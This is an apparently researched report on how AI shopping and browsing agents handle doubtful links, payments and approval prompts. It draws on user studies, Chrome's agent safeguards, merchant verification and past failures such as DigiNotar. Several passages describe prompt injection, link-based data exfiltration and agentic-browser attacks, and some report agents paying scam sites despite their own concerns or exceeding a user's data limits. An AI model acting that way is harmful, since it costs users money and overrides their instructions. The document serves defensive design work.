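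The rule also assumes that a user who gets no link does nothing, but many will search for a shop themselves. If their own search takes £1 worth of time and has a 3% chance of leading to a fake shop, the agent's link is the better choice as long as its risk is below about 3.4% (3% + 1 ÷ 280). Withholding a link with a 2.5% risk would therefore leave such a shopper worse off. Not buying the bag would be better still for the shopper, but the agent can't assume they will do that.

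Averages also don't show who bears the loss. Fifty-five people saving £5 each does not make up for one person losing their rent money. An agent can allow for this by giving large losses extra weight. For example, doubling *L* to £550 lowers the limit for the shop to 0.9%.

The formula should include only the benefit to the user. A developer that earned a commission on each sale would have a reason to expose users to more risk. OpenAI states in a March 2026 explanation of its rules for models that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

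### When the agent misjudges the risk

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is roughly right. Suppose it puts a shop's risk at 1% when the real figure is 4%. It expects an average gain of £2.20 and gives the link, but the true average is a loss of £6.20. If it puts the risk at 4% when the real figure is 1%, it withholds a link worth £2.20 on average. In this example, underestimating the risk costs almost three times as much as overestimating it. An agent that thinks 1% and 4% equally likely should use the average, 2.5%, and withhold the link.

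An agent can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular kind of site. For example, it might overestimate the risk of shops run by famous brands and underestimate the risk of obscure shops, and the two errors could cancel out in a test. Its estimates can also go out of date as criminals redesign their sites.

Very low limits are hard to test because they require large samples. If a developer checks a random sample of links and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad links is below roughly 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that the rate is under 1.8% therefore takes about 170 shop links with no bad ones, and showing that it is under the bank's limit of 0.05% takes about 6,000 login links. A general risk score is unlikely to be that accurate, so for login pages the agent should rely on a stronger source, such as a regulator's register.

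### What users conclude when there is no warning

An agent that gives a link without comment implies that the site is fit to use. The implication is stronger if the agent has warned the user about other links, because the user can reason that it would have warned them about this one too if necessary.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that people reason this way about news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One randomly chosen group saw six of the false headlines labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a label, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The increase for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large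 as the drop for labelled ones.

The second experiment used a more visible label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all of whom sometimes shared political content online, chose which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps as well as "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines.

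| Share who would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline with a stamp | | | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps appeared, 38% of participants believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut this to 16% and removed the implied truth effect, but it also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

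Trusting an unstamped headline more is partly reasonable, because in the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The harm came from the other four, which were false but gained the same extra trust. The stamps still did more good than harm. Averaged over all the false headlines, the share that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21%.

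Whether warnings help depends on how many false headlines get one. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines, warnings make people believe and share false news more on average. They add that the effect may be weaker if people know that most headlines go unchecked.

The second experiment repeated the finding with a different label and question, but the same team ran both. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that "false" labels had no significant effect on how people rated unlabelled true headlines. That test was exploratory, and the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment was only about 1% of the scale, so another study could easily miss it. The effect is probably real when labels are prominent and people know someone is checking. None of these experiments tested links in a chat.

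A simple calculation shows how little a missing warning can mean. Suppose that 8% of the sites an agent might link to are bad, and that it flags 24% of those without ever flagging a good site. These figures are illustrative, although they match the share of ChatGPT answers that showed a risky site in Podqi's test and the share of those answers that included a warning. The chance that an unflagged site is bad is:

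(8% × 76%) ÷ (8% × 76% + 92%) ≈ 6.2%

When the agent gives no warning, the risk that a site is bad falls from 8% to 6.2%, so the site deserves only slightly more trust. The risk would fall much further if the agent caught most bad sites.

| Share of bad sites that the agent flags | Chance that an unflagged site is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% |
| 24% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 0.4% |

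If the agent catches 24% of bad sites but a user assumes it catches 95%, the user would think an unflagged site has a 0.4% chance of being bad. The true chance is about 14 times as high. With the earlier figures for a shop, the agent would have to catch about 79% of bad sites before its unflagged links were worth opening on average.

An agent could correct the false impression by marking the sites it has confirmed, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. But honest small shops that it can't confirm might then lose customers, just as people shared true headlines less when they had no stamp. The agent could also tell the user that it hasn't checked the other links. This would hurt the honest shops too, but the user would at least know why the mark is missing.

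### Four ways to handle a doubtful link

An agent with doubts about a site has four main options. It can block the link, which means refusing to give or open it and telling the user so. It can also give the link with a warning, offer a safer route to the same goal, or abstain, which means recommending no site because it has found none it can support.

The table compares these options for a shop with a 5% chance of being fake, using the same £5 benefit and £275 loss. The shoppers' behaviour is invented to show what each option's outcome depends on.

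| What the agent does | What the shopper does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the link without comment | Buys from the shop | −£9.00 |
| Blocks the link or abstains | Gives up | £0 |
| Blocks the link or abstains | Searches alone, at a cost of £1 and a 3% risk | −£4.40 |
| Warns | Turns back 60% of the time, from real and fake shops alike | −£3.60 |
| Warns | Turns back from 95% of fake shops and 40% of real ones | +£2.16 |
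| Gives a safer route | Buys elsewhere, at a 0.1% risk and £2 of extra cost or trouble | +£2.72 |

Withholding a link makes most sense when the evidence is nearly conclusive, for example when a page copies a bank's login form and its domain is on a reliable blocklist. This protects people who would click past a warning in a hurry, and little is lost because nobody has a good reason to type their password into such a page. If a researcher or a suspicious customer wants to discuss the address, the agent can write it as unclickable text.

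Mistaken blocks fall mainly on small sites. Suppose an agent wrongly blocks only 1% of honest shops, or 10 out of 1,000, and 50 of the 1,000 are new. If the agent relies heavily on a domain's age, all ten blocked shops could be new ones, and one new shop in five would disappear from its answers. The owners might never find out why customers weren't coming. A developer that blocks sites should measure mistakes separately for new and small businesses, and give owners a way to appeal.

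Blocking is harder to defend for contested sources. A state broadcaster may be a poor source on a war, but a reader may want to know what it tells its audience. Experts can also disagree about a source, or change their minds about it. If an agent blocks such sites, its developer decides what users may read through it. The agent can instead cite the broadcaster for what it claims, say who controls it and look for independent evidence about the claim.

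A warning leaves the decision to the user, who may know something the agent doesn't. The shopper may have bought from the shop before, or be paying with a card that refunds fraud. As the table shows, if people turn back equally often from real and fake shops, a warning only reduces the average loss. Giving no link would then be better, provided they didn't search somewhere riskier instead. Warnings work better when users can tell real shops from fake ones, but people on a convincing clone often can't. The browser studies also found that warnings lose their effect when they appear too often.

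Even a neutral warning can hurt an honest site. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports an experiment in which the label "AI-Generated" lowered people's belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for the label "False", even though "AI-Generated" described only how the image was made. A shopper could likewise read "this shop's domain is three months old" as an accusation. An agent should mention such a fact only if it raises the risk enough to matter, and should explain how much it matters.

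For a bank login, it is usually safest for the agent to give the address in the regulator's register, or to suggest the bank's app or the customer's own bookmark. This removes most of the risk while keeping most of the benefit. Gal Moyal of Noma Security, quoted in Security Magazine, recommends that software confirm who owns a domain before an AI suggests it for logging in.

A bookmark won't always help. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* gives a question from Netcraft's 2025 test in which a user asked for Wells Fargo's login address because their bookmark wasn't working. The agent needs a second route for such a user, such as the register. A bookmark is also unreliable if the customer saved the wrong page.

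Safer routes favour organisations already in a register or on a brand's list of sellers. If an agent always sent shoppers to a department store instead of an unfamiliar shop, it would protect them from most clone sites, but small honest shops would struggle to win new customers. The agent could reduce this harm by checking the small shop first and switching to a safer route only if real doubts remain.

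An agent should withhold a link when the request has no good answer, as when shoppers asked for Russell & Bromley bags after the official shop had closed, or when it has too little evidence even to estimate the risk. But someone who still wants the bag will look elsewhere, and may be less likely to find a trustworthy seller. So the agent should explain what it looked for and what would settle the question, so that the user can continue the search from there.

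### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published guidelines mostly favour informing users over deciding for them. They also support blocking in some cases, since refusing to link to a criminal copy of a bank's login page serves the aim of a customer who wants to reach their bank. But it would be paternalistic for an agent to refuse to link to an unusual but legal shop because it thinks the customer could spend their money better.

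OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, included a commitment to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, listed in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them, honesty and human agency, apply directly to doubtful links. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

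According to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model can raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect on a choice they may regret. But it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to reach. For links, this supports telling a shopper why a shop looks doubtful and then respecting their choice. It also counts against silently removing sites from an answer, because users can't question a decision they don't know about.

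These broad principles don't specify how much risk is too much. They also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which can differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models, which predate today's GPT-6 models, had compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how well the models handle unsafe links.

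OpenAI also checks links, but to address a different danger. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that an attacker can trick an agent into opening a URL that contains private information, such as the user's email address, and then read that information in the website's logs. This can happen in the background, for example when the agent loads an image.

To prevent this, OpenAI checks whether the exact address is in an index of public pages, built by software that has no access to users' conversations. If it is, the agent can open the address automatically. If not, the system either directs the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

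OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but found two problems. A link to a trusted site can redirect the agent to an attacker's site. A strict list would also cause many false alarms on ordinary sites, and users might learn to click past the warnings without thinking.

The company says the check doesn't show whether a page is trustworthy. A cloned shop can pass because its pages are public and may well be in the index, while a harmless private link to a shared document can fail.

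Users may not realise this, because the warning is titled "Check this link is safe". The text below explains the privacy risk, but someone who reads only the title could assume that links without the warning have passed a general safety check. This would be another example of the implied truth effect, although nobody has tested for it with this warning. A narrower title, such as "This link may share your conversation", would make the mistake less likely.

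## What must change when the agent logs in or pays for the user?

A user who gets a link can still look at the site and change their mind. If the agent signs in or pays, the last chance to stop a mistake is often a prompt asking the user to approve the action. People approve most of these prompts, including many they should refuse. In a 2026 study of coding prompts, paid testers stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Better prompts would help, but agents also need firm limits on what they can do and a way to check sellers that doesn't rely on the user's attention.

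### Where a shopper can still catch a mistake

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy a handbag for up to £250, and the agent picks a cloned shop.

| Step | Shopping by hand | The agent shops and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a shop | The shopper can compare several shops and their addresses. | The shopper may see only the agent's choice. |
| Opening the site | The shopper sees the address and any full-page warning. | The shopper sees these only by watching the agent's browser window. |
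| Reading the terms | The shopper may notice an odd fee or a missing returns policy. | The shopper relies on the agent's summary. |
| Signing in or entering a card | The shopper can stop if something looks wrong. | The shopper can refuse, if the agent asks. |
| Paying | The shopper can check the seller and the total. | The shopper can check them if the agent asks and the prompt shows them. |
| After paying | The shopper can spot the charge and dispute it. | The same. |

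Few people will watch the agent's window, since that takes about as long as doing the shopping themselves. An agent that runs on a company's servers may not have a window to watch. The user then has only the agent's summary of the site to rely on, and if the agent has mistaken a fake copy of a shop's site for the real one, it will describe the copy as the real shop at every later step.

A password manager can still protect the user when an agent logs in. It normally fills in a saved password only on the domain the password belongs to, so it won't give a clone of a shop's site the password for the real one. This doesn't help at a shop where the user has no account.

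The agent receives the site's address but may make little use of it. When Wu and colleagues hid the address from agents on their rebuilt scam sites, the share of tasks in which the scam succeeded rose by only about two percentage points. Those sites all had other clear warning signs, so the address could matter more on a careful clone of a real site.

### How agents spend other people's money

Agents in the same tests were far more careful about sharing sensitive details than about making payments. They completed the harmful step in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that involved handing over login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, agents went ahead in 23% of payment tasks and in fewer than 1% of the others. One agent noted that a site required a payment of 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, but still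 paid.

Agents that continued despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often said the user had not agreed to the site's terms. In 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. The reasons a model gives may not be what caused its behaviour, but a user who says "spend up to £250" can't assume that every agent will understand the limit the same way.

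Agents that fell for a scam typically took only two actions between seeing the main warning sign and completing the harmful step. Only 13 of the 492 opened a page with the shop's terms, reviews or contact details. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, but a short warning about scam sites helped a lot.

*AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a larger test, in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average (37% × 9 ÷ 8).

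Claude Opus's result shows that a model can avoid this trap completely. The 37% doesn't estimate how many real purchases would go wrong, because most real offers are not fake and the rate depends on how the agents encountered this one. It also isn't directly comparable to the rates in Wu and colleagues' tests, since even a genuine shop can advertise a fake deal.

An agent can also buy the wrong thing even when there is no fraud. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payment company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 attempts. About 57% of all attempts succeeded, and the best two agents succeeded 82% of the time.

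In Visa's test, another agent played the buyer, who had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. For example, the buyer might need a television that works with a child's games console and comes with a 30-day return period. Shopping agents that didn't ask the right questions often bought an unsuitable product or failed to suggest a suitable one. Visa's Rubail Birwadker said, "We're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective."

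### Chrome's limits on where an agent can act

A browser can enforce some limits on an agent regardless of what the agent decides. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which separates the sites an agent can read from those where it can also click and type. The planning model proposes sites, and a separate check determines whether they are relevant to the task. That check receives no text from web pages, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

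A second model then compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, and can reject the action. After repeated rejections, the agent can return the task to the user.

Chrome's agent must ask the user before opening sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or medical records. It must also ask before signing in with Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the saved passwords. Google promises less for payments, saying only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase and either ask for permission or have the user complete the step. Users can follow the agent's steps in a log and take over at any time.

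Most of these measures protect against prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions to the agent that didn't come from the user. They do less against a cloned handbag shop, because the shop is relevant to the task, buying a bag there matches the user's goal, and the shop probably isn't on a list of banking and medical sites. Chrome also scans pages for ordinary scams, but Google's list of dangerous sites misses most phishing addresses. If the scan misses the clone, the payment prompt may be the only protection.

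### Why older browser protections don't carry over

The same-origin policy in browsers generally stops one site from reading a user's data on another. For example, a malicious page in one tab can't read the user's email in the next. An agent can get around this separation because it reads many sites and may be logged in to several of them as the user.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes tests of several agentic browsers. The company made agents repeat false information, leak data from sites where the user was logged in, and sign the user in to someone else's account. The paper does not name the products, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not which browsers were vulnerable or how common the problem is.

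One proposal is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins. The user could sign in again when a task needs an account, which is safer but less convenient. Another is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. After reading one site, an agent could contact only that site, and once it had read several, it could contact none.

That last rule would prevent ordinary comparison shopping, because an agent that had read two shops' pages could not buy from either. The agent might solve this by comparing shops in one session and paying in a new one that contains only the chosen shop. Chrome's looser design lets an agent use several sites if they are relevant to the task.

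Participants in the W3C discussion also pointed out that an agent can click "yes" on a shop's "Are you sure?" page, so the user may no longer get time to reconsider. The browser or payment service therefore has to ask the user somewhere the agent can't click. One participant suggested letting users grant access to particular accounts at the start of a task and keeping everything else logged out.

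Another participant pointed out that even with a firm price limit, an agent might be persuaded to buy a slightly more expensive product than necessary. MIT Media Lab found that the order of products, their prices and ratings, and short persuasive messages influenced agents far more than they influenced people.

The choice of model can also affect how good a deal the user gets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods on people's behalf, and those with a stronger model got better results. A prompt that correctly shows a price within the user's limit doesn't show whether a better agent would have paid less.

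### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the largest set of figures on approvals. Claude Code is an agent that writes software. In its manual mode, it asks users for permission to run commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic provided better evidence in a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the habituation found with security warnings.

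An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was explaining why it would ask users for fewer approvals, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also weren't risking their own code. A shopper asked once a week to approve spending their own money would probably take more care than a tester on their fiftieth prompt, and "pay £250" is easier to understand than a line of code. Nobody has run an equally large test with purchases.

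Other evidence points to problems with the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Some cases had both problems.

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have wanted to improve the plans rather than prevent harm, but they evidently read many of them. So an agent could ask the shopper to approve the shop and the product before it goes to the checkout.

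Checking earlier may also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirmations during a task cut completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agent still needs to limit how often it asks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that work freely inside a restricted area and ask only before leaving it. A shopping agent could browse and fill a basket freely, then ask before sharing personal details or paying.

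### What an approval prompt should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of a prompt affects people's decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless, but the agent has copied the full invoice rows into the file.

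The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
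| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence, for example that the file came from the full invoice rows, may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The estimated reduction after statistical adjustment was 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

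Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they also rejected some safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 purchases were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would stop about 8 unsafe purchases and 140 safe ones. Real shoppers would probably approve more of both, because they would rarely see an unsafe one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone and using stronger warnings when it can't. A card payment that the user can dispute is much less risky than a cryptocurrency transfer. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent sent a $150 rental deposit to a private individual, even though the site said the deposit would not count towards the rent. An approval prompt that showed only the amount would have left out both warning signs.

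For the handbag, the prompt might contain the following. The shop and its details are invented.

| Item | What the user sees | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | "Harbour Bags Ltd" | The payment company's record of the seller |
| Domain | "harbourbags.example" | The browser |
| Amount | "£240 once, including delivery" | The payment request |
| Check | "The bag's maker lists this shop as a seller" | The software's log of pages visited |
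| Undoing it | "The shop says it accepts returns for 30 days" | The shop's terms |
| Difference from the request | "The shop is adding a £12 membership fee" | A comparison of the request with the checkout |

The last item should appear only when the site has added something the user didn't ask for. It addresses the main confusion in Wu and colleagues' tests, where agents treated a request to buy something as agreement to whatever terms the site set. The prompt can take its checks from the agent's four-part report on the site, but should show only what matters for this payment.

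Approval should apply only to the payment the user saw. If the payee, domain or amount changes afterwards, the software should ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user refuses permission. That may suit a shopper who has rejected a suspicious shop and is happy to try another, but the software also needs to let users end the task if they no longer want the item.

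### Is approval meaningful if the agent supplies all the information?

If an agent mistakes a clone for the real shop and asks, "Buy the bag from the official shop for £250?", a "yes" shows only that the user wants to buy the bag from the official shop at that price. It doesn't show that they accepted the risk of paying an impostor, because the agent told them the shop was official. Their approval also adds no independent check on the shop's identity.

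People who shop for themselves also get most of their information from someone with an interest in the sale, but they can check the address, search for complaints or compare another shop. An agent's user could do the same, but would repeat much of the work they had delegated.

Approval is still useful for things the user knows better than the agent, such as whether they wanted one bag or two, or whether they meant to start a subscription. Users usually don't know which company owns a domain, so there is little point in asking them to confirm it. Software should check the owner against a reliable record and stop the payment if the two don't match.

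Hossain and colleagues built a system of this kind for the user's own restrictions. It records what the agent does and ignores the agent's description. When the system could block actions, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 malicious tests, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. The system records where data came from, so it can detect that a file contains prohibited data, but it needs outside evidence to determine whether a shop is genuine.

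A meaningless approval could also leave the user responsible for the loss. Roberts reports that it is still unclear who should pay when an agent makes a rogue purchase. If clicking "yes" made the user liable, developers would have a reason to ask for approval even when it protected nobody. A fairer rule would hold users to what the prompt showed them, not to facts it left out or got wrong.

### Who checks the seller?

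The payment industry has worked much more on proving agents' identities to shops than on proving shops' identities to agents. *The trust gap in AI commerce* (Jones, 2026) describes several systems for checking the buyer's side. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses digital signatures to help shops recognise legitimate agents. Mastercard links payment details to a particular agent and to what the user has agreed to. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol adds signed limits on how much an agent can spend.

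These systems can stop a criminal's software from posing as a shopper's agent, and a spending limit can reduce the damage from a mistake. But a genuine agent with a valid £250 limit can still pay £250 to a clone. American Express covers mistaken purchases by registered agents, so some users could get their money back afterwards.

Visa's Agentic Directory comes closest to checking the seller. It lists merchants that Visa has verified as legitimate participants, and agents that use Visa's system will deal only with those merchants. Visa also has a tool, Agent Score, that tests whether an agent can use a shop's checkout. A fraudulent shop could do well on that test, because a working checkout isn't evidence of who owns the shop.

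Other companies rely on checks they have already made. PayPal automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants for sales through AI services. Shops on Shopify or Etsy have also passed those platforms' checks. Jones considers this the most practical solution for now, and notes that the cloned Russell & Bromley shops had not gone through any such extra checks. He works for a payments consultancy, which may make him favour a solution run by payment companies, but the gap in checks he describes is real.

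A verified merchant may also not be the shop the user wanted, and some fraudulent shops pass payment companies' checks. A useful directory would link each seller's legal name, domain and payment account, and list the brands that had authorised it to sell their goods. The agent's software could then block the payment if the checkout domain didn't match the account receiving the money.

A directory protects only payments that go through it. A fraudulent shop can ask for a bank transfer instead. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents completed 22% of the scams that directed payment to a private individual. An agent's software could stop the agent from making such payments and leave them to the user. For a small shop that isn't in the directory, the software could require the user's approval and a payment method that allows disputes, so that new businesses could still make sales.

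## How can people avoid depending on one agent's judgement?

People are safest when a second check uses different information from the agent, because it is then less likely to fail on the same site. Asking another AI model is a weaker safeguard, because its errors may be correlated with the agent's. If two checks each miss 5% of bad sites, both miss 0.25% of them when their errors are independent, but 2.6% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In a 2026 test, the errors of leading models from three companies had a correlation of 0.56. If everyone relies on the same agent, one error or break-in can also defeat the whole protection. This has happened to earlier endorsers on the web, and some of the safeguards that followed would suit agents too.

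### How one break-in exposed about 300,000 people

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT's investigation, describes how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July created the first rogue certificate. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for Google's sites.

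Attackers used that certificate to impersonate Google for weeks. They probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, so people who typed Google's domain name correctly still reached the attackers. Most browsers accepted the certificate because it came from a trusted authority. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and identified at least 531 rogue certificates.

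The attack became public on 28 August, after Chrome showed an error to a user in Iran. Google had built into Chrome a short list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. This second check worked because it didn't depend on DigiNotar.

DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers the intruder had broken into, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries couldn't rule out further rogue certificates. Browsers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and its honest customers had to replace their certificates. The company filed for bankruptcy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*.

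An AI agent could fail in a similar way if an intruder changed the list of official domains it consults. It would send a bank's customers to a clone of the bank's website and truthfully report that it had checked the list.

### One wrong character in Google's list

A simple mistake by one endorser can also mislead everyone who relies on it. On 31 January 2009, Google labelled almost every search result "This site may harm your computer". eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch* explains that someone had accidentally added "/" to the list of dangerous addresses, which Google's software matched to every address on the web. Users who clicked a result anyway reached a warning page.

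The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results 'may harm your computer'* (2009) quotes Google's explanation for the warnings, "human error". They appeared between about 6:30 and 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, but Martin's *Google confesses to human error* (2009) gives the duration as about 40 minutes.

Google could fix the mistake quickly because it was obvious. The opposite mistake, in which a list clears a fake shop, might go unnoticed until customers complained. Before releasing a new list, a developer could test it on sites already known to be good or bad, then give it to a small share of users first. These checks would catch many errors of both kinds, but a slow release would delay protection against fake shops that last only hours.

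### Seals that sites paid for

An endorser's business model can make its judgement unreliable even if nobody hacks the endorser. In the 2000s, many websites displayed privacy seals from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without seals, drawing on a list of about half a million popular sites.

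The evidence of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software signed up with single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
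| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A TRUSTe seal should therefore have made visitors slightly more suspicious. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. It also earned a fee only when it accepted a site. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change.

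BBBOnLine charged similar fees but had a better result, so payment alone doesn't explain TRUSTe's. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new applicants. Its better result is also uncertain, because it rests on only three untrustworthy sites.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, but such errors would affect sites without a seal too. TRUSTe also said that two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name had left its programme, and that its database had listed a third by mistake. SiteAdvisor tested for different things from TRUSTe, whose rules were mostly about privacy, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, the difference between sites with and without a seal remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways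 to fail the tests.

### What OpenAI earns from sellers

AI developers now have a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first ads in February, for American adults using the free version or the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

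OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for choosing ads, in which a language model interprets the conversation and suggests suitable ones. This makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a place in the answer. But OpenAI has a reason to favour conversations that lead to advertising, since its ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August.

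An ad can also work as an endorsement. A shopper who sees a shop's ad directly below ChatGPT's advice may assume that ChatGPT has checked the shop. OpenAI uses a "Sponsored" label and a grey background to prevent confusion. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* points out that Google's search ads once had a coloured background too, which faded to white over the years.

Even a clear ad label doesn't show whether the advertiser is honest. Fake shops posing as ALDI and Davines have reached the top of Google's sponsored results, and OpenAI now has five times as many advertisers to screen as it did in August. The possible harm is also growing, because OpenAI now allows some health and finance ads. It changed its ad rules four times between March and August (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

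OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A shopper could move from an agent meant to serve them to one a seller pays for, without leaving the conversation.

Sellers' payments can also affect rankings. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not influence product results, but whether a merchant offered Instant Checkout was one factor in ranking merchants that sold the same item. Outsiders could test for favouritism by comparing the rankings of paying and non-paying merchants with the same prices and stock. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) begins outside research on ChatGPT's ads with a large-scale analysis of who sees them.

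### Do different AI models catch each other's mistakes?

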